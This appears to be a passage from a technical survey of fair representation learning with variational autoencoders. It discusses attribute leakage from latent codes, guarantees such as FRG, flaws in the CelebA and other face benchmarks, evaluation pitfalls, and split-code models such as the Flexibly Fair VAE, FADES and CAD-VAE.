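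Using the mean is common because it is less noisy and gives the same code every time. Creager and colleagues trained classifiers on CelebA to predict heavy make-up from a VAE's codes after deleting the coordinates meant for the sensitive attributes. Classifiers trained on means were more accurate than those trained on samples, but had a much larger parity gap. The example above suggests this happened because the penalty meant to keep the sensitive attributes out of the other coordinates acted on samples, so small differences between the groups' means could remain. Creager and colleagues settled on samples and drew a new one for each face in every training batch, since using a single fixed sample per face led to overfitting.

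However, anyone who can repeatedly sample codes for the same face can also average them, and averaging 25 samples undoes most of the protection in the table. If the aim is to hide the sensitive attribute a from the people who use the codes, it is safer to give them one sample per person and keep the encoder private.

Other work on VAEs has found similar differences between samples and means. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) measured total correlation, which is zero when the coordinates of a code are independent. On a dataset of simple coloured shapes, stronger regularisation lowered the total correlation of the samples but raised that of the means.

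The means of coordinates that look unused can also carry labels. A common rule counts a coordinate as unused if the variance of μ across the data is below 0.01. If μ is ±0.05 for the two gender groups, its variance is 0.0025, yet an attacker can guess gender correctly 52% of the time from one sample and every time from the mean. In *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026) studied 180 trained models and found that after rescaling, unused coordinates still revealed class labels and other image properties. The effect was strongest in VAEs whose prior depends on a label. In ordinary VAEs of the same capacity, the unused coordinates predicted the label no better than chance.

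### Guarantees and what they cost

An attacker can show that a code leaks the sensitive attribute, but a failed attack does not show that the code is free of it. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020) prove in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* that for some encoders no test on a finite sample can rule out a leak. Suppose an encoder gives each photograph a unique serial number, in no particular order. An attacker trained on 10,000 numbers labelled with gender does no better than chance on new numbers, but someone with the full list of numbers and genders is always right. The true parity gap is 1, while the measured gap is 0.

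Their remedy is to add Gaussian noise of a fixed size σ to the code. There is then a test whose measured gap falls short of the true worst gap by, on average, no more than

2 × exp(r² / 2) × (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

where r is the length of the longest possible code divided by σ, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people tested in each group. With 10,000 people per group and r = 1, the shortfall is at most 0.07. With r = 3 the formula gives 3.6, which is useless because a gap cannot exceed 1, and getting back to 0.07 would take about 30 million people per group. The noise has to be about as large as the signal for the guarantee to mean much. A VAE does not meet this condition automatically, since it sets its own σ and makes it small on the coordinates that matter most for reconstruction.

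*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* presents FRG, a method that lets the user set the largest acceptable parity gap ε and a failure probability δ. FRG guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no classifier that uses its codes will have a gap above ε. If it cannot guarantee this, it returns "No Solution Found" instead of an encoder.

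FRG sets aside part of the data, 10% in the experiments, for a final test. On the rest, it trains a VAE with a conditional decoder, constraining the estimated gap between the groups' shares of positive predictions, and then trains an attacker on the VAE's codes. The attacker predicts the sensitive attribute a for the held-out people, and FRG computes an upper confidence limit on the gap in those predictions.

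Suppose ε = 0.08 and δ = 0.1, and the attacker labels 52% of group 1 and 48% of group 0 as group 1, a gap of 0.04. With 1,000 pairs of people, one from each group, the limit on the gap is about 0.077, which is below ε, so the encoder passes. With 500 pairs the measured gap is the same, but the limit is about 0.092 and FRG returns nothing. It does not then try another encoder, because repeated tests on the same people would eventually pass one by luck.

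FRG's guarantee depends on three assumptions. The people who later use the system must come from the same population as the data. The test sample must be large enough for the estimates to be roughly normally distributed. The attacker must be the best possible one, but FRG uses a trained neural network instead. This last assumption is the weakest, because one attacker has often found what another missed. If the network misses a pattern, as logistic regression misses the matching signs in the example at the start, the confidence limit applies only to that network, and a better attacker could exceed it.

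In tests on income and health records with δ = 0.1, FRG stayed within the limit ε in at least 90% of the 20 trials per setting and returned an encoder in at least 90%. With only 20 trials, a method with a true failure rate of 25% would still have about a 9% chance of showing two or fewer failures. Six earlier methods, including the adversarial one by Madras and colleagues, either exceeded the limit more often or predicted less accurately. Several of them met the limit on validation data but exceeded it on test data.

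One of the six, FARE, also certifies its codes. It allows only a limited number of different codes, which makes them easier to count, but its certified limits were often several times larger than the ε the user wanted. A variant of FRG limits an upper bound on I(a;z), so it doesn't have to assume a perfect attacker. This variant was so conservative that the gap stayed near zero when the user had allowed 0.2, and accuracy fell.

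The main method's loss of predictive usefulness is clearest when the limits are strict. For predicting income on Adult with gender hidden, ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01, the result depended on how much safety margin FRG added during training. With a small margin, it never returned an encoder. With a medium margin, it did, and the AUC for income was 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. With a larger margin, it always returned an encoder, but the codes met the limit because they were useless for predicting income, with an AUC of 0.50 and a parity gap of zero.

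## Image benchmarks and how results on them are scored

A code that reveals nothing sensitive may also be useless, as FRG's strictest codes for predicting income showed. *TraceDiffusion* (2026) found the same problem with images. It trained an encoder to identify a person while hiding that person's attributes, and compared several ways of hiding them. With gradient reversal, the encoder also lost the identity at every code size from 8 to 512 numbers. The nearest match to a code was the right person less than 1% of the time, even on the training data. Such a code can pass any test for leaks, so a benchmark also has to score how much useful information the code keeps.

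### Shapes with a built-in bias

Creager and colleagues built an artificial benchmark, DSpritesUnfair, from an existing set of about 700,000 images. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows one white shape on a black background. A program drew the images from known settings: three shapes (square, ellipse, heart), 6 sizes, 40 rotations, and 32 positions in each direction. In the original set every combination is equally common, so no setting predicts another. Creager and colleagues instead draw each pair of shape and horizontal position with probability proportional to

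i/3 + (j/32)³

where i is the number of the shape and j the number of the position. They then reduce each setting to a yes-or-no label, such as square or not, and left half or right half. The usual task is to predict the half without treating squares differently from other shapes.

The paper describes the correlation as positive, but the printed formula gives a negative one. If the shape and position indices both start at zero, squares land in the right half 94% of the time, and ellipses and hearts together 64%, because the term i/3 is zero for squares but adds equal weight to every position for the other shapes. The sign does not affect the parity gap, which is an absolute value. A classifier that predicts position perfectly would have a gap of 0.30.

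Artificial data has labels with no mistakes. One can also compute how well the other settings predict the shape without any image, and a code that keeps all those settings must reveal at least that much about the shape. Creager and colleagues plot this value next to their results. Success on this data is weak evidence about faces, because shape is a single, cleanly defined setting, while gender affects hair, jaw and make-up all at once.

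### CelebA

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, and each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels such as Smiling, Eyeglasses and Heavy Makeup. It has no race labels, and *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder* (2026) notes that the dataset's makers did not try to balance it demographically.

The difficulty of a CelebA test depends heavily on which two labels are paired. In *Model Debiasing via Gradient-based Explanation on Representation*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) computed the parity gap that a perfect classifier would have. With gender as the sensitive attribute, the gap is 0.094 for Oval Face and 0.398 for Attractive. By the base-rate bound, the error rates of the two groups would therefore add up to at least 0.398 under exact parity on Attractive. Heavy Makeup is so closely tied to gender that *SHaSaM* (2026) excludes it, although Creager and colleagues chose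 it as their test label. Many recent comparisons use Smiling, which is an easier test. *CAD-VAE* reports that GVAE, an earlier method, had an equalized odds gap of 0.047 for Smiling, 0.484 for Blond Hair and 0.564 for Attractive.

CelebA's attribute labels are unreliable. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) note that the dataset's creators say only that a professional company assigned the labels. Wu and colleagues had two people independently label the same 1,000 images. They also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate face images and counted how often CelebA's labels for the two copies disagree.

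| Label | Two annotators disagree | CelebA contradicts itself |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Smiling | 14.1% | 3.9% |
| Young | 16.9% | 3.7% |
| Heavy Makeup | 18.1% | 4.9% |
| Attractive | 37.7% | 9.5% |
| Oval Face | 46.6% | 10.6% |

Zhang and colleagues used Oval Face to show that their method does no harm when there is little bias to remove. Accuracy barely changed as the gap shrank, but this is a weak test because two people looking at the same face agree about its shape only slightly more often than chance.

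Label errors also limit how well any classifier can score. If errors in the labels of the two copies are independent, a contradiction rate of 3.9% means that about 2% of the Smiling labels are wrong, which limits accuracy to about 98%. Klein and Nabi report 98% for their method, while the six methods they compare it with score between 84% and 92%. Their result needs replication because it leaves almost no room for real mistakes.

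Error rates in CelebA are often much higher for one value of a label than for the other. Wu and colleagues checked at least 500 images for each value of the 12 labels that people can assign consistently. Of the faces marked as bald, 43% were not, and of those marked as having a beard, 39% had none. For gender, the error rates were 4.2% among faces marked male and 0.2% among the rest. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) examined five labels and estimated that around 30,000 images were mislabelled. *MAAD-Face* (2020) judged 85% of the labels correct overall.

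CelebA records gender as a single true-or-false label, Male. Papers treat everyone without the label as a woman, and the data have no value for people who are neither, or whose photograph does not settle the question. The close agreement between annotators shows that they read faces alike, but not that they are right about the person's gender. A parity gap on CelebA therefore measures the difference between people who look male to an annotator and everyone else.

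### UTKFace

UTKFace has over 20,000 faces of people aged 0 to 116, with labels for age, gender and ethnicity. A common task is to predict whether someone is over 35, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Unlike CelebA, it allows tests on race, but papers often merge the five ethnic categories into two, such as "white" and "non-white" in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025). Merging can hide large differences between groups. For example, the parity gap between white and non-white people is zero if a classifier accepts 50% of white people, 80% of one non-white group and 20% of another of the same size.

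UTKFace is also small. If a tenth of the images are held out for testing, the test set has about 2,000 faces, or 1,000 per gender, and the parity gap has a standard error of about 0.02. *CAD-VAE* reports a gap of 0.137 on UTKFace for its own method and 0.139 for an earlier method, FADES. Both figures are averages over five runs, which reduces the noise, but not enough to make a difference of 0.002 meaningful.

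### The audit

Creager and colleagues score an encoder with an audit that imitates a vendor who receives codes and has a question of its own. For CelebA it runs as follows:

1. Train the encoder on the training images, with labels for the sensitive attributes (Chubby, Eyeglasses and Male) but not for Heavy Makeup.
2. Freeze the encoder and compute codes for images it has never seen.
3. Delete the coordinates meant to hold the sensitive attribute in question.
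4. Train a small neural network to predict Heavy Makeup from what is left, with no fairness term in its loss.
5. Measure the network's accuracy and parity gap on test images.

The measurement is repeated for each sensitive attribute and for 12 combinations of two, such as men without glasses. The combinations matter because a classifier can treat men and women alike, and people with and without glasses alike, but still treat men with glasses badly.

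Because the encoder is trained without the Heavy Makeup label, the audit tests whether its code can be reused for a new task. But the audit measures the gap for only one classifier on one task, so it does not replace an attacker that tries to recover the sensitive attribute from the code.

### Pareto fronts

An audit produces two numbers, and improving one often worsens the other. Here are four invented models that predict the same label:

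| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 0.30 |
| B | 80% | 0.12 |
| C | 78% | 0.18 |
| D | 70% | 0.03 |

B is both more accurate and fairer than C, so there is no reason to choose C. No model beats A, B or D on both scores, so these three form the Pareto front. Which of them is best depends on how much accuracy one would give up for a smaller gap. Combining models can also give results between theirs. For example, tossing a coin for each person to decide whether to use A's prediction or B's gives 82% accuracy and a gap of at most 0.21.

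To compare two censoring methods, researchers train each at many values of the censoring weight λ and plot its front of accuracy against gap. If one method's front has higher accuracy at every gap, that method is better on this task.

A table with one result per method cannot show how each method trades accuracy against fairness. *CAD-VAE* tunes seven methods for the smallest equalized odds gap and reports one result for each. For Smiling, its own method beats the other six on both accuracy and equalized odds. On accuracy and parity gap, three methods are on the Pareto front: CAD-VAE (92.3% and 0.112), the model of Creager and colleagues (89.2% and 0.072), and FairDisCo (83.9% and 0.051). The table does not show whether the model of Creager and colleagues would match CAD-VAE at a weaker fairness setting. A gap reported without accuracy is even less informative. The appendix to *Null-sampling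 for Interpretable and Fair Representations*, by Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues, lists a method with a parity gap of 0.00 on CelebA but an accuracy of only 52%.

Fronts can also mislead if the methods get different ranges of λ. The same λ can have different strengths in two programs. If one program sums the squared error over 12,288 pixel values and another averages it, λ = 1 is 12,288 times as strong in the second, relative to reconstruction. Narrow ranges can also make a baseline look weak. The model of Creager and colleagues has two weights, one for storing the attribute in its own coordinate (α) and one for keeping the parts of the code independent (γ). On DSpritesUnfair they tried α up to 1,000 and γ from 10 to 100, and the parts separated better as α grew. When Zhang and colleagues used this model as a baseline on CelebA, they varied both weights only from 1.0 to 6.4. The best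 ranges may differ between the two datasets, so it is unclear whether the baseline did worse because of its settings.

Choosing the best models by their test scores adds a further bias, because some score well by luck, as happens when someone picks the best of several attackers. If twenty models each have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent, the best of them on 2,000 test images will score about 1.7 points above its true accuracy on average. A method tried with more settings has more chances to score well by luck, so one should choose the models for the front on validation data too.

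### Scores for the rebuilt picture

Papers use three kinds of score to measure how well the decoder can rebuild the face, which accuracy and the parity gap do not measure. These scores can give conflicting results.

Squared error favours blurry reconstructions and depends on the pixel scale. The same reconstructions have four times the squared error when pixels run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1.

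The ELBO combines reconstruction likelihood with a KL penalty, so it can stay the same when reconstructions get worse if the KL penalty shrinks to match. It also depends on the decoder's assumed distribution. Narrowing a Gaussian decoder's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, per pixel value before reconstruction error is included, which is about 28,000 nats for an image of 12,288 values. ELBOs from two papers are comparable only if the decoders use the same distribution and the images use the same scale.

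FID does not compare a picture with its original at all. It uses the mean m and covariance matrix C of a vision network's features, computed once for the real images and once for the rebuilt ones:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A decoder that ignored the code and returned a photograph of some other celebrity would have an FID near zero and a very large squared error. FID is therefore good at detecting blur, but it cannot detect that the decoder has rebuilt the wrong person.

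*CAD-VAE* describes its "ΔFID" score in two ways. The main text describes it as the increase in FID over plain reconstruction, but the appendix defines it as the FID between the original images and those rebuilt after shuffling parts of the codes. *CAD-VAE* reports a ΔFID of 1.07 for its own method. This is very unlikely to be a VAE's full FID, since *Causal-Adapter* reports 59.4 for a VAE on CelebA, so it is more likely the increase. We can tell little from an increase of 1 about how blurred the plain reconstructions were.

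To weigh the cost of removal, one needs accuracy, fairness, leakage and reconstruction for the same codes. Papers that work with CelebA seldom give all four:

| Paper | Accuracy and fairness | New attacker on the codes | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creager and colleagues | Fronts | On the shapes only | No score |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fronts | For gender | No score |
| Klein and Nabi | One point | For identity, not gender | Pictures |
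| *CAD-VAE* | One point | None | FID after changes to the code |

Zhang and colleagues come closest on leakage. A new classifier predicted gender with 80% accuracy from their plain VAE's ten-number codes and with 67% accuracy from the codes after their strongest treatment. Given the relation between accuracy and parity gap, a gap of roughly 0.34 is possible even at 67%. Pictures can show large losses, and Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a "severe degradation in reconstruction quality" in theirs, but plotting reconstruction against fairness requires a numerical score.

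### One known label

Another common shortcut is to score the code on a label that the encoder saw during training. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is misleading. Suppose a code z of 512 numbers lets a classifier g predict smiling with 90% accuracy and a gap of 0.10. If we replace the whole code with the single binary digit g(z), the accuracy and gap stay the same, although the new code no longer describes glasses, hair or pose. The fairness of the one-digit code is even easier to check, because only four yes-or-no classifiers of a single binary digit exist.

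The TransFair benchmark gives the encoder one known label and then tests its codes on four others, at least one of which must be nearly unrelated to the known label. On each task, a classifier trained on the original data must have a parity gap between 0.05 and 0.5, so that there is a disparity to reduce. Its accuracy should be 70% to 90%, and more than 5 points above always predicting the majority class. TransFair contains census records of 183,896 Californians and 218,415 health records. The sensitive attribute is sex in the census data and being over 60 in the health data. The table shows the known label and three of the four test labels for the census data.

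| Label | Agreement with the known label | Accuracy on original data | Parity gap on original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 (known) | 100% | 80.0% | 0.065 |
| Income over $30,000 | 81.0% | 80.1% | 0.055 |
| Commuting time | 59.3% | 72.7% | 0.066 |
| Weeks worked | 54.5% | 82.1% | 0.054 |

Agreement is the share of people for whom two labels have the same value. Pouget and colleagues treat 50% agreement as independence, but independent labels agree for 50% of people only when at least one of the labels is evenly split. Two independent labels that are each true of 70% of people agree for 58% of them.

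The re-test covered five methods that use only the known label to judge how useful a code is. All five did reasonably well on closely related labels and much worse on weakly related ones. On the health data, some supposedly fair codes produced a larger parity gap than classifiers trained on the original records, whose gaps on the three least related labels were between 0.17 and 0.24. FARE found a reasonable trade-off when trained directly on one of the difficult labels, so the labels were not too hard in themselves.

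The ranking of methods also changed with the label. FARE seemed best on the known label, while sIPM-LFR matched or slightly beat it on other labels. Pouget and colleagues then gave FARE a reconstruction objective, which groups similar records instead of records with the same label. This improved results considerably on labels weakly related to the known one and worsened them on closely related labels. The same kind of change to two other methods brought only small gains on some labels and left the codes useless for others.

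A VAE trains on reconstruction, so scoring it on a single known label is likely to undervalue it against methods that train on that label. This happens in *CAD-VAE*, whose own encoder trains on the Smiling labels while the model of Creager and colleagues does not. TransFair covers only tabular personal data, but CelebA's 40 labels would allow the same design for faces.

### Re-tests on images since 2025

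Recent image comparisons are hard to combine. Klein and Nabi copied the results of earlier methods from the paper that introduced FADES. *CAD-VAE* reports that every method was tuned for its own comparison, yet most of its CelebA figures for the same six methods are within about 0.01 of the copied ones. For GVAE, it reports an accuracy of 0.919 and gaps of 0.047 and 0.131, while Klein and Nabi have 0.92, 0.05 and 0.13. The two tables should probably not count as independent tests.

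Papers can also run different tests on the same dataset and labels. *AIM-Fair* (2025) and *CAD-VAE* both predict Smiling on CelebA with gender as the sensitive attribute, but *AIM-Fair* trains on 20,000 images chosen to be biased. An ordinary classifier had an equalized odds gap of 25.3 points in *AIM-Fair*, while all seven methods in *CAD-VAE* had gaps below 8 points. *SHaSaM* biases the training images and fully balances the test images, which removes the conflict between accuracy and parity that exists on the original CelebA.

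*Deep Fair Learning* (2025) re-tests older adversarial methods under common conditions. Its CelebA experiments include predicting the Young label, with black hair as the sensitive attribute. The table gives means, with standard deviations in brackets where the paper reports them.

| Method | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.0% | 19.5 |
| Madras and colleagues (2018) | 82.4% (0.5) | 8.6 (1.1) |
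| Zhao and colleagues (2019) | 82.6% (0.2) | 8.7 (1.4) |
| *Deep Fair Learning* | 81.7% (1.4) | 8.4 (2.5) |

The two older methods, which both use discriminators, did about as well as the new one. Each more than halved the gap but lowered accuracy by roughly 2.5 points. However, black hair is a poor stand-in for a protected group, and Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed about it on 23% of images.

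*Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset that avoids some of CelebA's flaws. It contains 100,000 faces in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. At least three people labelled each image, and the majority label was used. The labels include race as well as gender and age. Lin and colleagues ran existing fairness methods on this dataset and on CelebA, UTKFace and FairFace, a set of 108,501 faces balanced across seven racial groups. The new images were harder for the methods, and results on them were more stable. The correlations between sensitive attributes and other labels change from one style to another, so a model that looks fair on photographs may not be fair on sketches.

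## Splitting the latent code into sensitive and non-sensitive parts

Censoring removes gender from the code, which blurs the rebuilt faces unless the decoder gets a gender label separately. Another approach keeps gender in the code but confines it to one part, b, and puts everything else in z. The decoder receives both parts, so it can rebuild the hair and jaw correctly, while a vendor who builds a classifier receives only z. This works much like a conditional decoder, except that the encoder computes b from the photograph, so a new face needs no label.

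### The Flexibly Fair VAE

Creager and colleagues built their Flexibly Fair VAE on this idea in 2019. It reserves one coordinate of b for each sensitive attribute, such as b₁ for gender and b₂ for glasses. One encoder can then meet different requirements. A vendor who must not treat men and women differently gets the code without b₁, and one who must also ignore glasses gets it without b₁ and b₂.

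The encoder outputs a distribution for z, as in any VAE, but a single number for each coordinate of b. Creager and colleagues tried adding randomness to b and found that it didn't help. The logistic function turns b₁ into the probability that the person is a man, so b₁ = 2 gives a probability of 88%.

For each photograph, training maximises

E[log p(x|z,b)] + α log p(a|b) − γ KL(q(z,b) ‖ q(z) q(b₁) q(b₂)…) − KL(q(z,b|x) ‖ p(z,b))

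The first term is the usual reconstruction term, with a decoder that receives both z and b. The α term encourages each coordinate of b to predict its own attribute. The γ term is a total correlation, where q(z,b) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. It is zero when z and the coordinates of b are mutually independent, even if the coordinates of z depend on each other. The last term is the ordinary KL penalty, with a Gaussian prior for z and a uniform prior for b.

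The total correlation says nothing about a directly, so it can't keep gender out of z without help from the α term. The rules of mutual information give

I(a;z) ≤ I(b;z) + H(a|b)

where H(a|b) is the uncertainty about gender that remains for someone who knows b. Even if z and b are exactly independent, z can contain information about gender that b lacks. Suppose z marks 5% of all faces as "certainly a woman" and 5% as "certainly a man", and b is always right about the unmarked faces but no better than a coin toss on the marked ones. Then b is right 95% of the time, and z and b are independent. Yet a classifier that accepts only the faces marked "certainly a woman" accepts 10% of women and no men.

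### A discriminator for shuffled codes

Total correlation compares two distributions that nobody can write down, so Creager and colleagues estimate it with a discriminator, following an earlier model called FactorVAE. This discriminator never receives an attribute label. It learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones:

1. Encode a batch of faces, which gives a pair (z, b) for each.
2. Copy the batch and shuffle each coordinate of b across the faces, so that one person's z sits next to another person's b.
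3. Train the discriminator to output d, the probability that a code is real and not shuffled.
4. Estimate the total correlation as the average of log(d / (1 − d)) over the real codes, and train the encoder to lower it.

Shuffling leaves the distribution of each part unchanged but makes the parts independent. Suppose z and b both reveal gender perfectly, and half the faces are women. The two parts always agree in real codes, but only half the time in shuffled codes. The best discriminator therefore gives a code whose parts agree a probability d = 2/3 of being real. The estimate is log 2, or 0.693 nats, which is exactly the information that z and b share. If z contains no information about b, real and shuffled codes have the same distribution, so d is 1/2 and the estimate is zero.

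The estimate is also zero when the discriminator has learned nothing, so this method has the same weakness as ordinary censoring. On small images of shapes, Creager and colleagues found that training was stable enough when they alternated single steps for the two networks and used the same optimiser settings for both.

### Good results on shapes, mixed results on faces

Creager and colleagues trained the encoder with labels for shape and size on DSpritesUnfair, a set of artificial images in which shape is correlated with position. They then trained a new classifier to predict which half of the image the shape was in. The baselines were a β-VAE, a FactorVAE, a version of the model without the total correlation penalty, and an ordinary classifier trained on the pixels. The β-VAE and FactorVAE have no labelled coordinate to delete, so the researchers deleted the one most correlated with the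 sensitive attribute.

When the sensitive attribute was size, which is unrelated to position in these images, every model had high accuracy and a small parity gap. When it was shape, the Flexibly Fair VAE removed almost all of the parity gap and lost very little accuracy. No baseline reduced the gap by more than about 0.05.

That small loss is less surprising given that only about 14% of the images are squares, by the printed sampling formula. The base rates differ by 0.30, so the base-rate bound allows exact parity with errors on about 4% of all images, if those errors all fall on squares.

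The weights α and γ need tuning together. Training became unstable when γ was large and α was small, and the sensitive and non-sensitive parts separated best when α was much larger than γ.

In a table of 1,994 neighbourhoods, the sensitive attributes were the share of Black residents, their average income, and the share of residents who speak English poorly. These attributes are correlated, so, unlike with the shapes, the coordinates of b can't both predict them accurately and be independent of one another. The model was generally more accurate than the baselines, but not for every combination of attributes.

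The shuffling discriminator did not scale well to CelebA, so Creager and colleagues replaced it with a formula that gives a direct but biased estimate of the probabilities. In the audit on Heavy Makeup, they compared the Flexibly Fair VAE only with a β-VAE, and neither was better in every comparison. For men without glasses, the Flexibly Fair VAE was more accurate at every size of parity gap. For people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses, none of its solutions had a small gap.

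### Where the moustache goes

A moustache is evidence of gender, and it may also help to predict a label such as Attractive. If the encoder stores this information in z, z reveals gender, but if it stores it in b, the vendor loses it when b is deleted. *FADES* (Jang and Wang, 2024) uses this example and baldness, which is related to both gender and hair colour.

The aims of a two-part code conflict when the label y and the sensitive attribute a are dependent, as they are in most fairness datasets. If z predicts y perfectly and b predicts a perfectly, z and b can't be independent, because y and a would then be independent too. With two equal groups and base rates of 0.7 and 0.3, y and a have 0.082 nats of mutual information, so z and b must have at least that much. Raising γ then only makes one of the predictions worse.

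The Flexibly Fair VAE trains without y, so the conflict appears later, when a vendor finds that useful information is missing. Zhang and colleagues expect deleting the sensitive coordinates to fail in two ways on real images, because a code has fewer coordinates than a face has independent features. The deletion removes some information the vendor needs, and it leaves proxies for gender, such as hair length or a beard, in the other coordinates.

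There is evidence that each part can hold information that belongs in the other. In *README*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2020) trained new classifiers on each part of a Flexibly Fair VAE's code for CelebA faces. Classifiers predicted Attractive with 67.4% accuracy from the sensitive part and 62.7% from the non-sensitive part. The non-sensitive part still predicted gender with 69.1% accuracy, compared with roughly 60% for always guessing "woman". However, Park and colleagues gave the sensitive part 30 coordinates, and a single coordinate has much less room for information about attractiveness.

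Jang and Wang demonstrate the second failure with the Flexibly Fair VAE. They encoded an image of a man with a moustache and gradually replaced the sensitive part of its code with the sensitive part from a woman's image. The decoder produced an image of a woman with a moustache, so information about the moustache must have been in the non-sensitive part, which a vendor would receive.

Zhang and colleagues respond by keeping the whole code. They train a classifier to predict gender from it and use the classifier's gradient to find how much each coordinate contributes. While the vendor's classifier trains, they shift every code slightly in the direction that makes gender harder to predict and the label easier, with a limit on the size of the shift. After training, they use the unshifted codes. The encoder therefore doesn't need retraining when the sensitive attribute changes. But the code still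 contains information about gender, so the method protects people only if every vendor trains this way.

### A third part for shared information

Park and colleagues' own model, FD-VAE, splits the latent code into three parts of 20 numbers each: a label part, an attribute part, and a shared part for information that predicts both. A shuffling discriminator pushes the three towards independence. One classifier learns to predict y from the label part, and another learns to predict a from the attribute part. Two adversaries learn to predict a from the label part and y from the attribute part, and the encoder is trained to make them fail. Information about a moustache would help the first adversary if it were in the label part and the second if it were in the attribute part. That leaves the shared part, and the reconstruction term rewards the encoder for storing it there.

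To predict the label y, one discards the attribute part and passes the shared part through one more layer, trained against an adversary that predicts the sensitive attribute a. The classifier receives the sum of this layer's output and the label part.

The table shows the results in Park and colleagues' 2021 published version of *Learning Disentangled Representation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification via Fairness-aware Information Alignment*. The label is Attractive and the sensitive attribute is gender. The equalized odds gap here is the average of the gaps in true positive and true negative rates.

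| Model | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap, in points | Equalized odds gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 70.6% | 27.2 | 28.7 |
| Flexibly Fair VAE | 62.2% | 15.0 | 16.6 |
| Flexibly Fair VAE, also trained on the label | 66.3% | 15.6 | 17.2 |
| Ordinary adversarial censoring | 64.5% | 7.6 | 10.7 |
| FD-VAE without a shared part | 64.1% | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| FD-VAE, label part only | 60.3% | 1.8 | 2.1 |
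| FD-VAE, label part and unfiltered shared part | 67.1% | 19.8 | 20.8 |
| FD-VAE, label part and filtered shared part | 64.1% | 1.3 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement over the Flexibly Fair VAE comes from the adversaries, not the shared part. In the ablation in *README*, adding the classifier for y lowered the equal opportunity gap only from 17.7 to 15.6 points, and adding the adversaries then lowered it to 3.4. The full model has the same accuracy as the version without a shared part, and its gaps are smaller by 2.1 and 0.8 points. Park and colleagues report their best results for fairness, without repeated runs, so differences this small may be due to chance.

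Some of the other gains in fairness come from classifiers that perform poorly. With Wavy Hair as the label, *README* reports an equal opportunity gap of 13.4 points for FD-VAE, compared with 21.1 for the Flexibly Fair VAE. But FD-VAE's classifier found only 3.8% of the men with wavy hair and 17.2% of the women. On UTKFace, where the test set was balanced so that guessing gives 50%, FD-VAE predicted whether someone was under 35 with 54.1% accuracy and an equal opportunity gap of 2.0 points, compared with 60.7% and 24.6 points for a plain VAE.

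### FADES

FADES splits the code into four parts, which I will call z_Y for the label y, z_A for the attribute a, z_R for information shared by the two, and z_X for the rest, such as the background. One classifier predicts y from z_Y and z_R, and another predicts a from z_A and z_R. Because both classifiers use z_R, they can both be accurate without z_Y and z_A having to share any information.

To remove what remains, Jang and Wang penalise the conditional mutual information between the predicted label and the attribute, given z_R:

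I(ŷ;a|z_R) = H(ŷ|z_R) − H(ŷ|a,z_R)

To estimate the penalty, the method pairs one person's z_R with the z_Y of everyone in a batch and averages the classifier's predictions. It then repeats this with only the women's z_Y, and again with only the men's. The penalty is the entropy of the overall average minus the mean entropy of the two group averages. If the label is Smiling and the average prediction is 0.6 with the women's z_Y, 0.4 with the men's and 0.5 overall, the penalty is 0.693 − 0.673 = 0.020 nats. It is zero if the two group averages are equal.

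The encoder could also make this penalty zero by putting everything about y and a into z_R. Another term prevents this by rewarding uncertain predictions from z_R alone. On UTKFace, raising this term's weight β to 0.5 improved both accuracy and fairness, but raising it further made fairness worse. Jang and Wang suggest that too large a weight pushes the shared information back into z_Y and z_A. They describe FADES as working without adversarial training, although it still uses the shuffling discriminator to keep the parts independent.

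Jang and Wang also tested reconstruction on coloured handwritten digits. In the training images, 70% of the digits had a colour tied to their class, while colours in the test images were random. A model that confuses colour with class will reconstruct some test digits wrongly. Classifiers with over 99.7% accuracy identified the correct digit in 93.5% of FADES's reconstructions and the correct colour in 95.3%, compared with 77.4% and 91.2% for the Flexibly Fair VAE.

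### CAD-VAE

CAD-VAE uses the same four parts, with 32 numbers each for z_Y, z_A and z_R and 416 for z_X. It keeps the same two main classifiers and adds two opponent classifiers, one that predicts a from z_Y and one that predicts y from z_A. Training alternates between updating the opponents on frozen codes and updating the encoder, with the opponents frozen, to make their predictions as uncertain as possible. The encoder's step applies the entropy objective of Roy and Boddeti to parts of the code.

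A further term controls what goes into z_R by rewarding predictions that are uncertain given z_R alone but certain given both z_R and the true label. *CAD-VAE* reports that raising the weight on this term or on the opponents improved both accuracy and fairness on CelebA up to a point, after which fairness kept improving but accuracy fell. Giving each of the three small parts more than 64 numbers made reconstructions worse.

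The opponents' objective comes from a chain of approximations, and one of them goes the wrong way. For the attribute, the quantity to minimise is

I(â;z_Y|z_R) = H(â|z_R) − H(â|z_Y,z_R)

where â is the predicted attribute. *CAD-VAE* treats H(â|z_R) as a constant and replaces H(â|z_Y,z_R) with H(â|z_Y), which an opponent can estimate from z_Y alone. Knowing z_R as well can only reduce the average uncertainty, so H(â|z_Y) is at least as large as H(â|z_Y,z_R). The encoder therefore minimises a lower bound on the dependence it is supposed to remove, and a low loss is no guarantee that the dependence is small.

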